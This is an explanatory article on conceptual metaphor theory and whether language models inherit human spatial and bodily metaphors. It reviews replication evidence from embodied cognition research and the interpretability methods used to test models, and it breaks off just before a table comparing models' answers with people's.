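# Do language models inherit human spatial and bodily metaphors in mathematics, code and ethics?

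## Conceptual metaphor, and what it would take for a model to inherit it

In cognitive science, a conceptual metaphor is a systematic mapping through which people understand one domain, such as time, in terms of another, such as space. The source domain, which supplies the structure, is usually physical, and the target domain, which receives it, is usually abstract. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson set out the idea in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), arguing that people think in these metaphors and that ordinary phrases like "prices rose" are a result. The theory belongs to embodied cognition, a family of views on which thinking depends on the body's systems for perception and action.

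Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text that people wrote, which is full of spatial and bodily metaphors such as high prices, dirty money and nested lists. Some models also learn from images, which give them a little more information about space, but a chatbot has never moved through a room or held an object. It may have picked up much of the human spatial and bodily thinking behind these phrases, or only the phrases themselves, and conversation alone can't show which. The question is harder to answer because psychologists still disagree about how much the metaphors shape people's own thinking.

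### Containment, worked through

People deal with containers all day. Evans and Green (2006), in the textbook chapter *Embodiment and conceptual structure*, quote Johnson's description of an ordinary morning, in which a sleeper comes out of a stupor, climbs into a robe and squeezes toothpaste out of a tube. The robe and the tube are physical containers, but the stupor is not. On Johnson's account, repeated experiences of this kind leave a child with an image schema, a simple recurring pattern of bodily experience, before the child can talk. Johnson (1989), in *Image-Schematic Bases of Meaning*, says that a schema is neither a proposition nor a detailed mental picture. The list of basic schemas is fairly short and includes objects, containers, paths, balance, cycles, force, and up and down.

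A container has an inside, a boundary and an outside. Lakoff and Johnson (1999), in *Philosophy in the Flesh*, draw two sorts of inference from this. The first needs only the layout. If a coin is in a purse and the purse is in a drawer, the coin is in the drawer, and nobody has to work this out step by step. The second needs a solid boundary. The wall of a box can protect the contents, stop them moving about and hide them from view.

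This physical side affects even small words like "in". English speakers say that a bulb is in a socket but not that a bottle is in its cap, although the geometry is the same. Evans and Green take the example from the linguist Claude Vandeloise, who explains that the socket holds the bulb in position, whereas the cap doesn't hold the bottle in position.

Lakoff (1993), in *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor*, argues that people understand categories as containers. We put things in a category or take them out of it, and the classical syllogism follows from the logic of nested containers: Socrates is a man, all men are mortal, so Socrates is mortal. English speakers also talk about arguments as containers, but they draw on different features of containers when they do.

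| Container | Category | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | Members | Content |
| Boundary | Conditions of membership | Whatever holds the content together; a gap is a "hole" |
| Outside | Non-members | Whatever is beside the point |
| The coin is in the purse, the purse in the drawer, so the coin is in the drawer | Socrates is a man, men are mortal, so Socrates is mortal | A step in a sub-argument is a step in the whole argument |
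| A solid boundary protects, confines and hides | Very little carries over | An argument can "hold water" or conceal an assumption |

The container metaphor fits categories well but not perfectly. Socrates is in the category of humans, and humans are in the category of species, yet Socrates is not a species. In set theory, x ∈ A and A ⊆ B together imply x ∈ B, but x ∈ A and A ∈ B do not. English uses "in" for both membership (∈) and inclusion (⊆), and a box inside a box could represent either one. Anyone who avoids concluding that Socrates is a species must therefore know something about categories that they did not learn from containers.

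Lakoff does allow for such knowledge. His Invariance Principle states that a metaphor preserves the image-schematic layout of the source, mapping insides to insides and boundaries to boundaries, as far as the target's own structure allows. For example, if you give someone a kick, they do not have it afterwards, because we know that actions stop existing once they are over.

Theories have foundations, but it sounds odd to say that a theory has no windows. In *Cognitive linguistics and metaphor research*, Gibbs reports the linguist Joseph Grady's explanation of why people have these mappings and not others. People constantly see levels rise as quantities increase, as when water is poured into a glass, and this gives them the primary metaphor "more is up". They have no similar experience linking theories to buildings, so Grady derives that metaphor from two primary ones, "persisting is remaining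 erect" and "structure is physical structure". Together these explain why a theory can stand or collapse, but they give it nothing that corresponds to windows. Combining "structure is physical structure" with "interrelated is interwoven" instead makes the theory a fabric, which can unravel.

If Grady is right, these metaphors come from experiences that a text-trained model lacks, such as seeing water rise. The model has only sentences written by people who had those experiences.

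### Other explanations of the same talk

The psychologist Gregory Murphy criticized the theory in 1996 on the grounds that the target has a structure of its own. *What is the explanatory value of a conceptual metaphor?* (McGlone, 2007) describes the two versions of the theory that Murphy distinguished. On the strong version, an abstract concept has no structure apart from its mapping to something concrete. That cannot be right, because a person who understood theories only through buildings would expect them to have stairwells and sprinkler systems, and would have trouble telling a theory from a building. On the weak version, people represent theories directly, but long exposure to hearing theories described as buildings has shaped the representation. This version is at least coherent, and it fits better with Lakoff's own Invariance Principle, which relies on the target having inherent structure.

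McGlone complains that the evidence for the weak version is circular. Researchers infer that people think of theories as buildings from the way they talk, then use that thinking to explain the talk. To break the circle, they would have to find a metaphor in one culture, find a culture that uses a different one, and show that members of the two cultures reason differently on a nonverbal task. McGlone judged that nobody in the field had got past the first step.

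Murphy proposes instead that the two domains are simply alike. Hours and points along a road both come in an order, so the same words suit both, and nobody needs to think about one through the other. McGlone cites a related proposal from the linguist Ray Jackendoff that space and time share abstract parameters, which are easiest to see in spatial language. Lakoff finds this sort of view bizarre. He argues that "ahead" means the direction in which one's head faces, so a neutral sense that doesn't involve heads looks like an invention. *The Murphy/Gibbs debate* (2011), a blogger's summary of the exchange, reports Murphy's reply that Lakoff and Johnson have assumed their conclusion. If only physical meanings count as literal, then "inflation is rising" is a metaphor by definition. The blogger fairly adds that Murphy has no clear test of metaphoricity either. Lakoff's point about heads is much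 better evidence of where the word came from than of how speakers use it today.

In McGlone's experiments, people read sentences such as one calling a lecture a three-course meal for the mind, which should call up the metaphor "ideas are food". When asked to paraphrase it, they rarely mentioned food and talked about quantity or quality instead. When asked for similar metaphors, they tended to compare the lecture to something like a truckload of information, and seldom to a food such as steak. A hint about large quantity also helped them recall the sentence far better than a hint about food. These results count against the claim that people retrieve a food mapping to understand the sentence, but they leave open whether such a mapping shaped the concept of an idea long before.

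The psychologist Raymond Gibbs has been the theory's main defender on this point. One of Murphy's objections was that love is described as a journey, an opponent, a hidden object and a form of insanity, and that these metaphors support incompatible inferences, so something above them has to choose among them. Gibbs replied that concepts are temporary constructions, which people assemble in working memory as needed. On this view, there is no single concept of love that the metaphors must describe consistently. *The Murphy/Gibbs debate* points out, though, that Lakoff places the conceptual system in long-term memory, so Gibbs's reply defends the theory only by changing it.

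Gibbs also appeals to evidence beyond English idioms. Across the Indo-European languages, words for seeing have repeatedly come to mean knowing. In American Sign Language, the sign for failing to get an idea across shows a projectile leaving the head and bouncing off a wall. These examples broaden the evidence considerably, but they still come from language. Gibbs and Sam Glucksberg's group separately measured reading times, and both found that people read an anger idiom no faster when it matched the metaphor of the preceding story than when it did not.

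The psychologists Dedre Gentner and Brian Bowdle offer a compromise in *Convention, Form, and Figurative Language Processing*. They argue that every metaphor involves lining up the structures of two domains, but that how people do it depends on the wording and on how familiar the figurative term is. The encyclopedia entry *Metaphor* (Flusberg and Matlock, 2026) describes the resulting "career of metaphor", in which people treat a new metaphor as an analogy and work out the correspondences. With use, the figurative meaning becomes an ordinary sense of the word, and people go straight to it. An experiment by Boaz Keysar and colleagues, which McGlone reports, fits this account well. Readers understood a sentence about wailing sirens in an argument faster after a passage with novel war imagery (verbal grenades, fortified barracks) than after one with stock phrases such as shooting down a claim,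 although both passages opened by comparing argument to war.

Jamrozik, McQuire and colleagues (2016) propose in *Metaphor* that repeated metaphorical use builds new abstract concepts, which keep the relations common to many mappings and lose most of the sensory and motor detail. If this process is well advanced by the time people write things down, a model may learn the finished abstraction without needing its bodily source.

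Another rival explanation comes from neuroscience. In 2003 Vincent Walsh proposed that the brain handles space, time and number with a single system for magnitude. People would then confuse long distances with long durations because one mechanism measures both. Both theories predict that space will affect judgements of time. Metaphor theory also predicts that the source (space) will influence the target (time) more than the target influences the source, whereas a single system gives no general reason for this asymmetry.

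Daniel Casasanto, a psychologist, used that difference as a test. In experiments he published with Lera Boroditsky in 2008, people watched lines grow across a screen and then reproduced either the length or the duration. Longer lines seemed to last longer, but duration had little effect on judgements of length. The asymmetry favours metaphor, and the task involved no metaphorical language. Casasanto later worked with Sarah Dolscheid and others on musical pitch, which Dutch speakers call high or low and Farsi speakers call thin or thick. When people sang back tones while watching irrelevant lines on a screen, the height of the lines shifted the pitch Dutch speakers sang, and the thickness shifted the pitch Farsi speakers sang. This experiment is very close to the three-step test McGlone had asked for.

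Casasanto has also insisted that people may think in metaphors without using the brain's sensory and motor systems to do so, a distinction the original theory blurred. The evidence for the bodily claim, that these systems are involved, is weaker than the evidence for mappings as such. Flusberg and Matlock note that a number of studies have failed to replicate effects of bodily sensation on abstract judgement, such as a warm cup making a stranger seem friendlier. A model might have the mappings even though it could not satisfy the bodily claim.

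Lakoff and Johnson would presumably doubt that a language model could have the concepts of front and back. They imagine a planet inhabited only by identical, stationary spheres that float in some medium and perceive equally well in all directions, and they conclude that such beings would have no concept of front or back. A language model is like these spheres in some ways, but it learns from text written by people whose bodies do have fronts and backs, and the thought experiment doesn't address that case.

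### How a model learns, and how people look inside it

A language model starts by splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and giving each token a list of numbers. The lists pass through many layers, often dozens. Each layer updates every token's list using information from other tokens, so "bank" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal weights to make that token more probable. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Further training then rewards useful answers and correct solutions.

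No one explicitly teaches the model about containers or categories during training. It learns about them only to the extent that doing so improves its predictions or earns reward.

The lists of numbers at each layer are the model's activations. The model computes them anew for each piece of text, while its weights stay fixed after training. A model could therefore have both Gibbs's temporary constructions, which would be in the activations, and Lakoff's standing correspondences, which would be in the weights. Researchers treat each list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The representational geometry of a set of concepts is the pattern of distances and directions among their points.

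A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. Suppose they collect sentences in which a coin is inside a box and others in which it is outside. They look for a direction w and a number b such that w·h + b, where h is the activations, is positive for "inside" and negative for "outside", then test the probe on new sentences. Success shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, and a poorly designed probe may just detect the word "in".

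Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing a property to look for in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. People then read the passages on which a feature is most active and label it. The label is an interpretation, so a feature labelled "containment" might respond to boxes, prepositions or packing lists.

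To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change its activations and watch how the output changes. In steering, they add a multiple of a chosen direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv, or substitute one direction for another. In ablation, they remove the direction, which for a v of length one means replacing h with h − (h·v)v. Using h − 2(h·v)v instead reverses the direction, so that whatever pointed towards "inside" now points towards "outside". The main advantage of studying this question in models is that researchers can reverse a single concept and leave the rest more or less alone, which psychologists have no comparable way to do in a person.

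### Four levels of inheritance

With these tools, "the model has inherited the metaphor" can mean at least four things, each more demanding than the one before.

- Vocabulary: the model uses the words correctly. It finishes "that argument doesn't hold" with "water".
- Behaviour: its answers shift as the metaphor predicts. Tell people that Wednesday's meeting has moved forward two days, and the new day is ambiguous. McGlone and Harding found that most people chose the later day if they had just read that "we passed the deadline", and the earlier day if they had read that "the deadline passed". A model at this level would shift in the same way.
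- Shared representation: source and target use the same internal structure. A probe that has seen only coins and boxes also separates members of a category from non-members.
- Causal use: changing the source representation changes reasoning about the target, more than the reverse. Flip the direction for "inside" and the model begins to get syllogisms wrong, while flipping the direction for category membership does less harm to its answers about boxes.

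A model's correct use of metaphorical vocabulary is weak evidence that it has inherited more than the words, since training rewards predicting the words people use. Behaviour is better evidence, but the model was probably trained on descriptions of the famous experiments, including the one with the meeting, so a fair test needs new items. Murphy's objection applies again to evidence from shared representations. If categories and containers really are alike in structure, a model that represents both well may represent them alike without any metaphor.

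The rival accounts make different predictions at the level of causal use. E(S→T) is the change in a model's answers about the target when researchers alter the source representation, and E(T→S) is the change in its answers about the source when they alter the target representation. If the figurative meanings are just separate word senses, both numbers should be near zero. If source and target share an abstract structure, or a magnitude system like Walsh's, both should be sizeable and roughly equal. If the relation is metaphorical, E(S→T) should be clearly larger than E(T→S).

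The raw effects can mislead, however, because altering some directions disturbs everything the model does. A fairer comparison divides each effect by the effect of the same intervention in the domain the direction came from, and so compares E(S→T)/E(S→S) with E(T→S)/E(T→T). Researchers should also check that a random direction of the same size has little effect, and that the result holds when the two sets of sentences share no words. Even then, an asymmetry is not conclusive. English uses spatial words for time much more often than temporal words for space, so a direction found in spatial sentences may already contain some temporal meaning. An asymmetry would therefore be strong evidence against a neutral magnitude system but weaker evidence for Lakoff's view.

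### Would word statistics count?

The main alternative explanation for any match between models and people is that word statistics alone produce it. "High" appears near both "price" and "mountain", and "in" appears with both boxes and categories. A system that tracks how often words appear together will reproduce these associations, even if it doesn't understand one thing in terms of another.

In one sense, statistical patterns in text must explain whatever a model trained only on text does, since it had nothing else to learn from. This explanation competes with the metaphor account only if it claims that simple co-occurrence counts can produce the result without any reuse of the source domain's structure. We can test that claim by building a table of which words appear near which and checking whether it shows the same pattern. If it does, finding the pattern in a large model shows little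 more than that the pattern is in the text. If the pattern appears in the model but not in the table, or if reversing "inside" spoils a syllogism that contains no spatial words, then co-occurrence counts alone are not enough.

If word statistics are enough for a model to learn some metaphor, the model seems to have inherited it at the levels of vocabulary and behaviour, as a child inherits an accent. It has taken over a habit from people, and the habit has consequences for anyone who relies on its answers. For shared representation and causal use, what the structure does matters more than where it came from. If a model learned to map categories onto containers and used that mapping to reason about categories, the mapping would lack a basis in bodily experience but would be a conceptual metaphor in every other respect.

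The work on pitch gives some support to the idea that a mapping learned from language can still be a conceptual metaphor. Dolscheid, Casasanto and their colleagues had Dutch speakers practise describing tones as thick and thin. Afterwards, the thickness of a line they saw affected the pitch they sang, much as it did for Farsi speakers. The Dutch speakers had learned the mapping from sentences, but they already knew what thickness was from handling things, whereas a model has to learn that from sentences too.

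## Which effects of bodily metaphor on people have replicated

Researchers test whether a model has inherited a metaphor in its behaviour by comparing its answers with people's. This requires reliable data on people, but some of the best-known findings about the body and abstract thought failed to appear again when psychologists repeated the experiments with larger samples.

### Handing someone a pen

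In 2002 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported the action-sentence compatibility effect. Participants read sentences on a screen while holding down the middle button in a row that ran away from the body. Some sentences described movement towards the reader ("Art handed you the pen"), some described movement away ("You handed the pen to Art"), and some made no sense. To report that a sentence made sense, participants released the middle button and pressed one either nearer to the body or farther from it. If people understand such sentences partly by simulating the action in the motor system, they should respond faster when the hand moves in the direction the sentence describes.

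Glenberg and Kaschak found that their 35 participants responded 155 milliseconds faster when the directions matched, just under 9% of the average response time. This supports the claim that understanding language draws on the systems for perception and action, but it isn't direct evidence for conceptual metaphor, because the sentences are literal. If that claim fails for literal sentences about handing over a pen, there is little reason to expect it to hold for metaphorical ones about handing over responsibility.

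Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, tested the effect on a much larger scale. The team included Kaschak, Glenberg and several other researchers who had published on similar effects. They used a 2006 version of the task, in which participants heard the sentences through headphones and a grey or black square showed them which key to press. Before collecting data, the team published their analysis plan and decided that an effect under 50 ms would be too small to matter and one over 100 ms would agree with the earlier literature.

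Eighteen laboratories recruited 1,492 students and kept 1,278 after exclusions. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect. Native English speakers took the following average times to lift a finger from the starting key:

| | Hand moves towards the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes movement towards the body | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| Sentence describes movement away | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

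The two matching cells averaged 1,935 ms, as did the two mismatching cells. The 95% confidence interval for the effect extended only about half a percent on either side of zero.

Prior knowledge doesn't explain the result. Only 2% of participants had heard of the effect, and a quarter had heard that understanding language might involve motor simulation, but neither group's responses differed detectably from the rest. Morey and colleagues caution that their result undermines similar studies but has no clear implications for other kinds of evidence, such as brain scans that show motor activity while people read. That is reasonable, although the motor activity could be a by-product of understanding a sentence.

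### Warm cups and warm people

The studies of warmth, unlike the pen sentences, involve a metaphor. English speakers call a friendly person warm, and Lawrence Williams and John Bargh reported in 2008 that physical warmth makes people judge others as friendlier. Their participants briefly held a cup of hot or iced coffee under a pretext, then read a description of a stranger and rated his or her personality. Those who had held the hot cup rated the stranger as warmer. The study had only 41 participants, and its result was right at the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.05). Koppang, Harem and colleagues (2024), in *Physical and social warmth*, calculate that the two groups differed by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.65).

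Later attempts did not reproduce that result. Koppang and colleagues report that Dermot Lynott's group ran three replications of a companion study, in which people held a hot or cold therapeutic pad, and that the results tended in the opposite direction. Christopher Chabris and colleagues then ran double-blind tests on samples of 128 and 177 people and found correlations of −0.03 and 0.02 between physical warmth and the judgements.

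Koppang's group ran a replication with 127 students in California and Norway. Each student held a cup of hot tea or iced water on the three- or four-minute trip to the testing room. About half then read the summary of the 2008 paper, which told them the hypothesis, and the others read about consumerism. The temperature of the cup had no reliable effect on the ratings, and knowing the hypothesis did not reliably change this. Students who held the hot cup gave slightly warmer ratings in California and slightly colder ones in Norway. The study settles little on its own because only 65 students were in the group that matched the original conditions, enough to detect an effect slightly larger than the original one but not a smaller one. The Chabris studies are better evidence that the effect, if it exists, is tiny.

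Williams and Bargh also reported that people who plotted widely spaced points on graph paper felt less attached to their families than people who plotted points close together. *Priming of Social Distance?* describes a failed replication with slightly more participants than the original 84.

Some results are positive. Schilder, IJzerman and Denissen (2014), in *Physical Warmth and Perceptual Focus*, repeated an experiment from their own laboratory and again found that a cue of physical warmth made people attend more to relations between things. However, they measured a style of perception, not judgements of someone's character. In a diary study that Koppang's group cite, 235 people rated themselves as more agreeable on days when they felt physically warmer. That correlation could have many causes, including illness and mood.

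### Where people put good and bad things

A large direct replication has reproduced one prominent finding. In the original experiment, which Casasanto published in 2009, participants read about Bob, a cartoon character who loved zebras and hated pandas, or the reverse. A picture showed Bob from above with an empty box on either side. Participants had to draw the animal he loved in the box that best represented good things and the one he hated in the other. Right-handers tended to put the good animal on the right, and left-handers on the left. Casasanto proposes that people come to associate good things with the side of their dominant hand because they act more fluently on that side.

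Yamada, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Where the 'bad' and the 'good' go*, repeated this experiment with 2,222 people in 12 countries, who wrote or typed the animals' initials instead of drawing them. Among right-handers, 61% put the good animal on the right, compared with 42% of left-handers (odds ratio 2.18, 95% confidence interval 1.57 to 3.06). The effect replicated, but it was modest, since about four people in ten put the good animal on the side of their weaker hand.

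Yamada and colleagues also conclude that culture does not determine the association, but their evidence for this is thinner. Only 154 participants were left-handed, ranging from 2 in China to 27 in Iran, so they could not test each country separately. In Iran, most right-handers put the good animal on the left.

The association between positive words and the dominant hand also depends on the task. *Space-valence mapping of social concepts* describes four earlier experiments in which people pressed keys in response to positive and negative words. When people judged whether each word was positive or negative, using a different hand for each answer, right-handers responded faster to positive words with the right hand and left-handers with the left. The pattern disappeared when right-handers only decided whether a string of letters was a word, and when people responded to just one kind of word.

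The 2024 replication tested only left and right. The evidence for up and down comes from separate studies, none of them a direct replication across many laboratories. *Appraisal of Space Words and Allocation of Emotion Words in Bodily Space* (Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) found that people placed positive words high and negative words low, and that the vertical direction mattered more than the horizontal. *Placing joy, surprise and sadness in space*, a later cross-linguistic study, describes the earlier findings on height as consistent. *Re-Examining the Automaticity and Directionality of the Activation* (Huang and Tse, 2015) found that people recognized positive words as positive more quickly at the top of a screen than at the bottom. This advantage disappeared when participants had to remember six digits, which suggests that people do not make the connection automatically.

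Left and right are more informative than up and down for studying language models. Both English and the experience of standing upright when happy link goodness with height, so a model that put good things at the top could have learned to do so from words alone. English also links goodness with the right, in idioms such as "right-hand man" and "two left feet" (Kominsky and Casasanto, 2013, *Specific to Whose Body?*). Left-handers hear these idioms all their lives and still tend to prefer the left. Their preference therefore cannot come from the idioms, and the obvious alternative is that it comes from having a body that works better on one side.

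### Crime as a beast or a virus

The experiments on crime use a metaphor in words rather than a bodily sensation, and psychologists still disagree about the result. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions had the same crime statistics.

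The researchers had first asked 28 other people how to deal with a literal beast or virus. All of those who imagined a beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, and all of those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. The prediction was therefore that readers of the beast version would favour police and prisons, while readers of the virus version would favour social reform, such as better schools and less poverty. Five experiments tested variations on this, with the following shares of people favouring enforcement:

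| What people read | After "beast" | After "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor developed over several phrases | 74% | 56% |
| One metaphorical word, in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| The word alone, in a synonym task before a report without it | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence; people chose an issue to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence; people chose an issue to investigate | 31% | 36% |

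The synonym task matters most for the theory, because if "beast" simply reminded people of cages, the word should have had an effect outside the report too, and it didn't. The metaphor also had no reliable effect when it came at the end of the report, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that it works by changing how people interpret what they read next. Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them. In the first experiment, only 3% named it as the most influential part of the report, and most people chose the statistics.

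The pair published further experiments in 2013, in which people chose among five policies. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) criticized the design of these studies. They had no version without a metaphor, so nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor increased support for enforcement or the virus metaphor reduced it. The pair also hadn't measured participants' opinions beforehand. The report participants read contained other metaphors, such as a city whose "defense systems have weakened", which could have extended either the beast or the virus metaphor.

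Steen's group added a version that simply called crime a problem and wrote another text without the supporting metaphors. In two of their four experiments, they also asked participants for their opinions before and after reading. The choice of metaphor made no difference in any of the experiments. The largest had 1,026 participants, enough to detect a small effect, and 53% of those who read "beast" chose an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% of those who read "virus". In the two experiments that measured opinions beforehand, participants moved towards enforcement after reading, whichever version they read.

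Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. In 2011, people rated these programmes at 59 on a scale from pure reform (0) to pure enforcement (100). In 2014, a new sample rated them at 37. Both research groups had counted the policy as enforcement. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, they found the metaphor effect in their new data and in the largest of Steen's experiments.

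Changing the scoring after a null result deserves some suspicion, even when independent ratings support the change, and the 2011 ratings came from only 35 people. The reply's better evidence is a new experiment in which 521 people chose between two policies, more street patrols and better education. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report that the metaphor again had its original effect, and neighbourhood watch cannot explain that result because it was not an option. They also dispute that "problem" is a neutral control, because replacing "beast" with "problem" removes the metaphor but also changes how vivid and alarming the sentence is.

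A German replication is weaker support than its conclusion suggests. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, had 115 people write their own solutions. Those who read about a beast proposed enforcement more often, with p = 0.034 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. For this analysis, the researchers left out the 26% of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When they included these, as the original scoring required, the difference was no longer significant. They also chose a sample size to detect an effect of w = 0.3, about twice the 0.15 and 0.17 that Thibodeau and Boroditsky found with the five policies.

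An effect of w = 0.15 is roughly a difference of 15 percentage points between two equal groups when opinion is evenly divided. The crime metaphor probably has some effect, but it seems to depend on the wording, the options and the period. In their review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), including Thibodeau, call linguistic framing powerful but say its effects are not inevitable.

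### How good is the wider literature?

Researchers tend to replicate famous studies, which may not be representative. *Studies reporting bodily feedback effects on motivation have poor evidentiary value* (Azaad, 2026) examines less famous studies of whether postures, facial expressions and movements change people's motivation. In a typical study, people lean forward or recline, and researchers measure how strongly they are drawn to something.

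Azaad used a z-curve, which estimates how many of a set of significant results would be significant again if someone repeated each study exactly with the same number of participants. The estimate is based on how far the results lie beyond the threshold for significance. When an effect is real and the studies are large enough to detect it, many results should lie well beyond the threshold. If most lie just past it, the studies were probably too small, or the researchers reported their results selectively.

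The estimate was 21% (confidence interval 13% to 25%) for 51 significant results from 18 articles. When Azaad replaced half of the results with simulated ones from well-powered studies, the estimate rose only to about 50%. The 21% figure applies only to motivation, and a few of the findings could be solid despite the low average. It also doesn't show that the effects are absent, since small studies can miss real effects.

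The review also shows how researchers could have obtained significant results without a real effect. Many of the studies compared electrical activity on the left and right sides of the front of the brain, which researchers can measure at several pairs of electrodes. One article reported a single pair in full, another averaged three pairs, and a third analysed three pairs separately and found effects at two. Having this choice of analyses makes chance findings much more likely unless researchers fix their plan in advance.

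Azaad also describes a case in which the result depended on how people were made to smile. In a well-known experiment, people who held a pen in the mouth in a way that forced a smile reported more amusement. Seventeen laboratories with over 1,800 participants could not reproduce this. Other researchers blamed the video camera in the room, but a later project with many laboratories removed the camera and still found no effect of the pen. People in that project who smiled deliberately did report more happiness, although people told to smile can more easily guess what the experimenter expects. Azaad cites a separate z-curve analysis of handedness and which side people consider good or bad, which found more robust evidence, in line with the 12-country replication.

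Skulmowski and Rey (2018), in *Adjusting Sample Sizes for Different Categories of Embodied Cognition Research*, propose a way to tell reliable effects from unreliable ones. They distinguish bodily activity that helps with the task, such as gestures that act out what a student is learning, from incidental cues, such as the weight of an object someone is holding. They expect incidental cues with little movement to be the least reliable, and recommend particular caution when only a metaphor links the cue to the task. The warm cup has all three features. Skulmowski and Rey acknowledge that meta-analyses have yet to confirm the pattern.

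### Why a failed replication does not refute the theory

A warm cup can change someone's opinion of a stranger only if the sensation activates the concept of warmth, the activation spreads to the concept of friendliness, and enough of it remains a few minutes later to outweigh the description of the stranger. A person could connect warmth with affection in long-term memory and still give the same rating with either cup. A null result in this experiment therefore counts against the idea that a brief sensation can influence a judgement, but it shows little about Lakoff and Johnson's main claim, which is about how people's concepts are organized.

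Zwaan (2021), one of the researchers behind the 18-laboratory study, makes a broader version of this point in *Two Challenges to "Embodied Cognition" Research And How to Overcome Them*. He argues that even the study's clear null result is evidence only against the effect as measured by that task. In his view, embodied cognition is a label for a loose collection of theories, some about metaphor and others about perception or the motor system, so no single experiment could refute it.

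Psychologists cited the warm-cup effect as support for the theory when the experiment seemed to work. If they now defend the theory by saying that it never implied the effect, the original result could not have supported it either. An effect supports a theory only if it is more likely to appear when the theory is true than when it is false. Someone who holds that a null result is no evidence against the theory is treating that result as equally likely in both cases. The effect must then also be equally likely in both cases, because the probabilities of finding it and not finding it add up to one, so finding it is no evidence for the theory.

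Defenders can avoid this if they name in advance the conditions under which the effect should appear. Azaad quotes published guidelines for replications in motivation research that advise researchers to consider the physical environment on the way to the laboratory and to track the experimenters' emotions and personalities. The original studies did not report such details, so nobody could reproduce them, and defenders could blame almost any failed replication on a difference in them.

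Some researchers prefer conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different task. Zwaan points out that these are biased in favour of the hypothesis. If the new task produces the predicted effect, it counts as a success, and if it doesn't, researchers can decide that the task was a poor test and leave the result unpublished. He proposes that supporters and sceptics design a range of tasks together, register them in advance and repeat each one directly.

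Conceptual metaphor theory is easier to test when it predicts a particular pattern rather than just some influence of the body. For example, Casasanto and Boroditsky's experiments with growing lines would have counted against the theory if length and duration had influenced each other equally.

### What a fair test of a model needs

Researchers who compare a model with people should choose an effect that has replicated in people. To test the warm-cup effect, they could describe a warm cup to a language model and then ask it to rate a stranger. If the model rated the stranger as friendlier, it would match the result of the 2008 paper but not the results of the larger replications. It might have associated the word "warm" with friendliness, or it might have learned the expected result from the paper.

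The crime experiments suit models better, because the people in them also received only text. However, the original article prints the report about Addison alongside the results, and the journal is free to read online, so training data drawn from a large part of the web very likely includes both. Only 2% of the native English speakers in the 18-laboratory study knew of the effect under test, but for a well-known experiment the equivalent figure for models may be close to 100%.

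Koppang's group tested whether reading about the original study changes how people respond to the cup by giving half of their students the paper's summary. The students' answers afterwards showed that they understood it, but reading it did not reliably change how the cup affected their ratings. This is only limited reassurance about models, because they learn by predicting text and could reproduce a published result for that reason alone.

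Asking a model whether it recognizes the experiment isn't enough to rule this out. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the 2013 follow-up by Thibodeau and Boroditsky, the metaphor influenced even people who couldn't remember it, and a model might be influenced by a study it can't identify. It would be better to write new materials about a different problem, with metaphors that the published experiments did not use, and to include a version of the synonym task to check for simple word association. Researchers should also choose the prompts and scoring beforehand, because it is easy to try hundreds of prompts and report only the ones that worked, which would repeat the mistakes that Azaad found in the motivation studies.

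The effects that failed to replicate can serve as a control. If a model shows the warm-cup effect as strongly as effects that have replicated, its answers probably reflect word associations or the published claims rather than how people actually respond.

A language model could have read that left-handers prefer the left, since more than 900 publications had cited Casasanto's paper by 2024. A match with the human results on handedness could therefore be misleading. If researchers asked a model to answer as a left-handed person and it put Bob's favourite animal on the left, its answer might look like a sign of something deeper than language, because English idioms associate good with the right.

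## Spatial intuitions and abstract words in models compared with people

Wicke and Wachowiak (2024), in *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models*, were the first to rerun psychologists' experiments on image schemas with language models as participants. In the three experiments they chose, people and models read words and judge how the words relate to space. None of the experiments involves a bodily sensation like holding a warm cup.

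Gibbs and colleagues published the first experiment in 1994. They gave 27 students 32 phrases containing the word "stand", such as "the clock stands on the mantle". The students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly each phrase related to balance, verticality, resistance, linkage and centre-periphery. The psychologists then repeated the experiment without "stand", so that "to stand the test of time" became "to pass the test of time".

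The second experiment, from 2001, used phrases with "on", such as "Pam is on a diet". Its 24 students rated how strongly each phrase related to support, pressure, constraint, covering and visibility. In the third, also from 2001, Daniel Richardson and colleagues gave 173 students 30 verbs, some concrete ("pushed") and some abstract ("obeyed"). For each verb, the students chose one of four simple diagrams, whose arrows pointed up, down, left or right.

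Wicke and Wachowiak gave the models one item at a time, because models given the whole list often repeated the same answer for every item. For the verbs, text-only models chose from the four direction words or from four arrow characters. The models tended to favour the first option, so the researchers ran all 24 orders. They chose their prompt wording by how reliably it produced a valid answer, not by how well the answers matched people's.

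The table shows the correlations between models' answers and people's. A correlation of 1 means a model put the items in the same order as people, and 0 means its answers had no relation to theirs. The rating columns are averages over five schemas, and the verb columns cover the choice of a vertical direction over a horizontal one.

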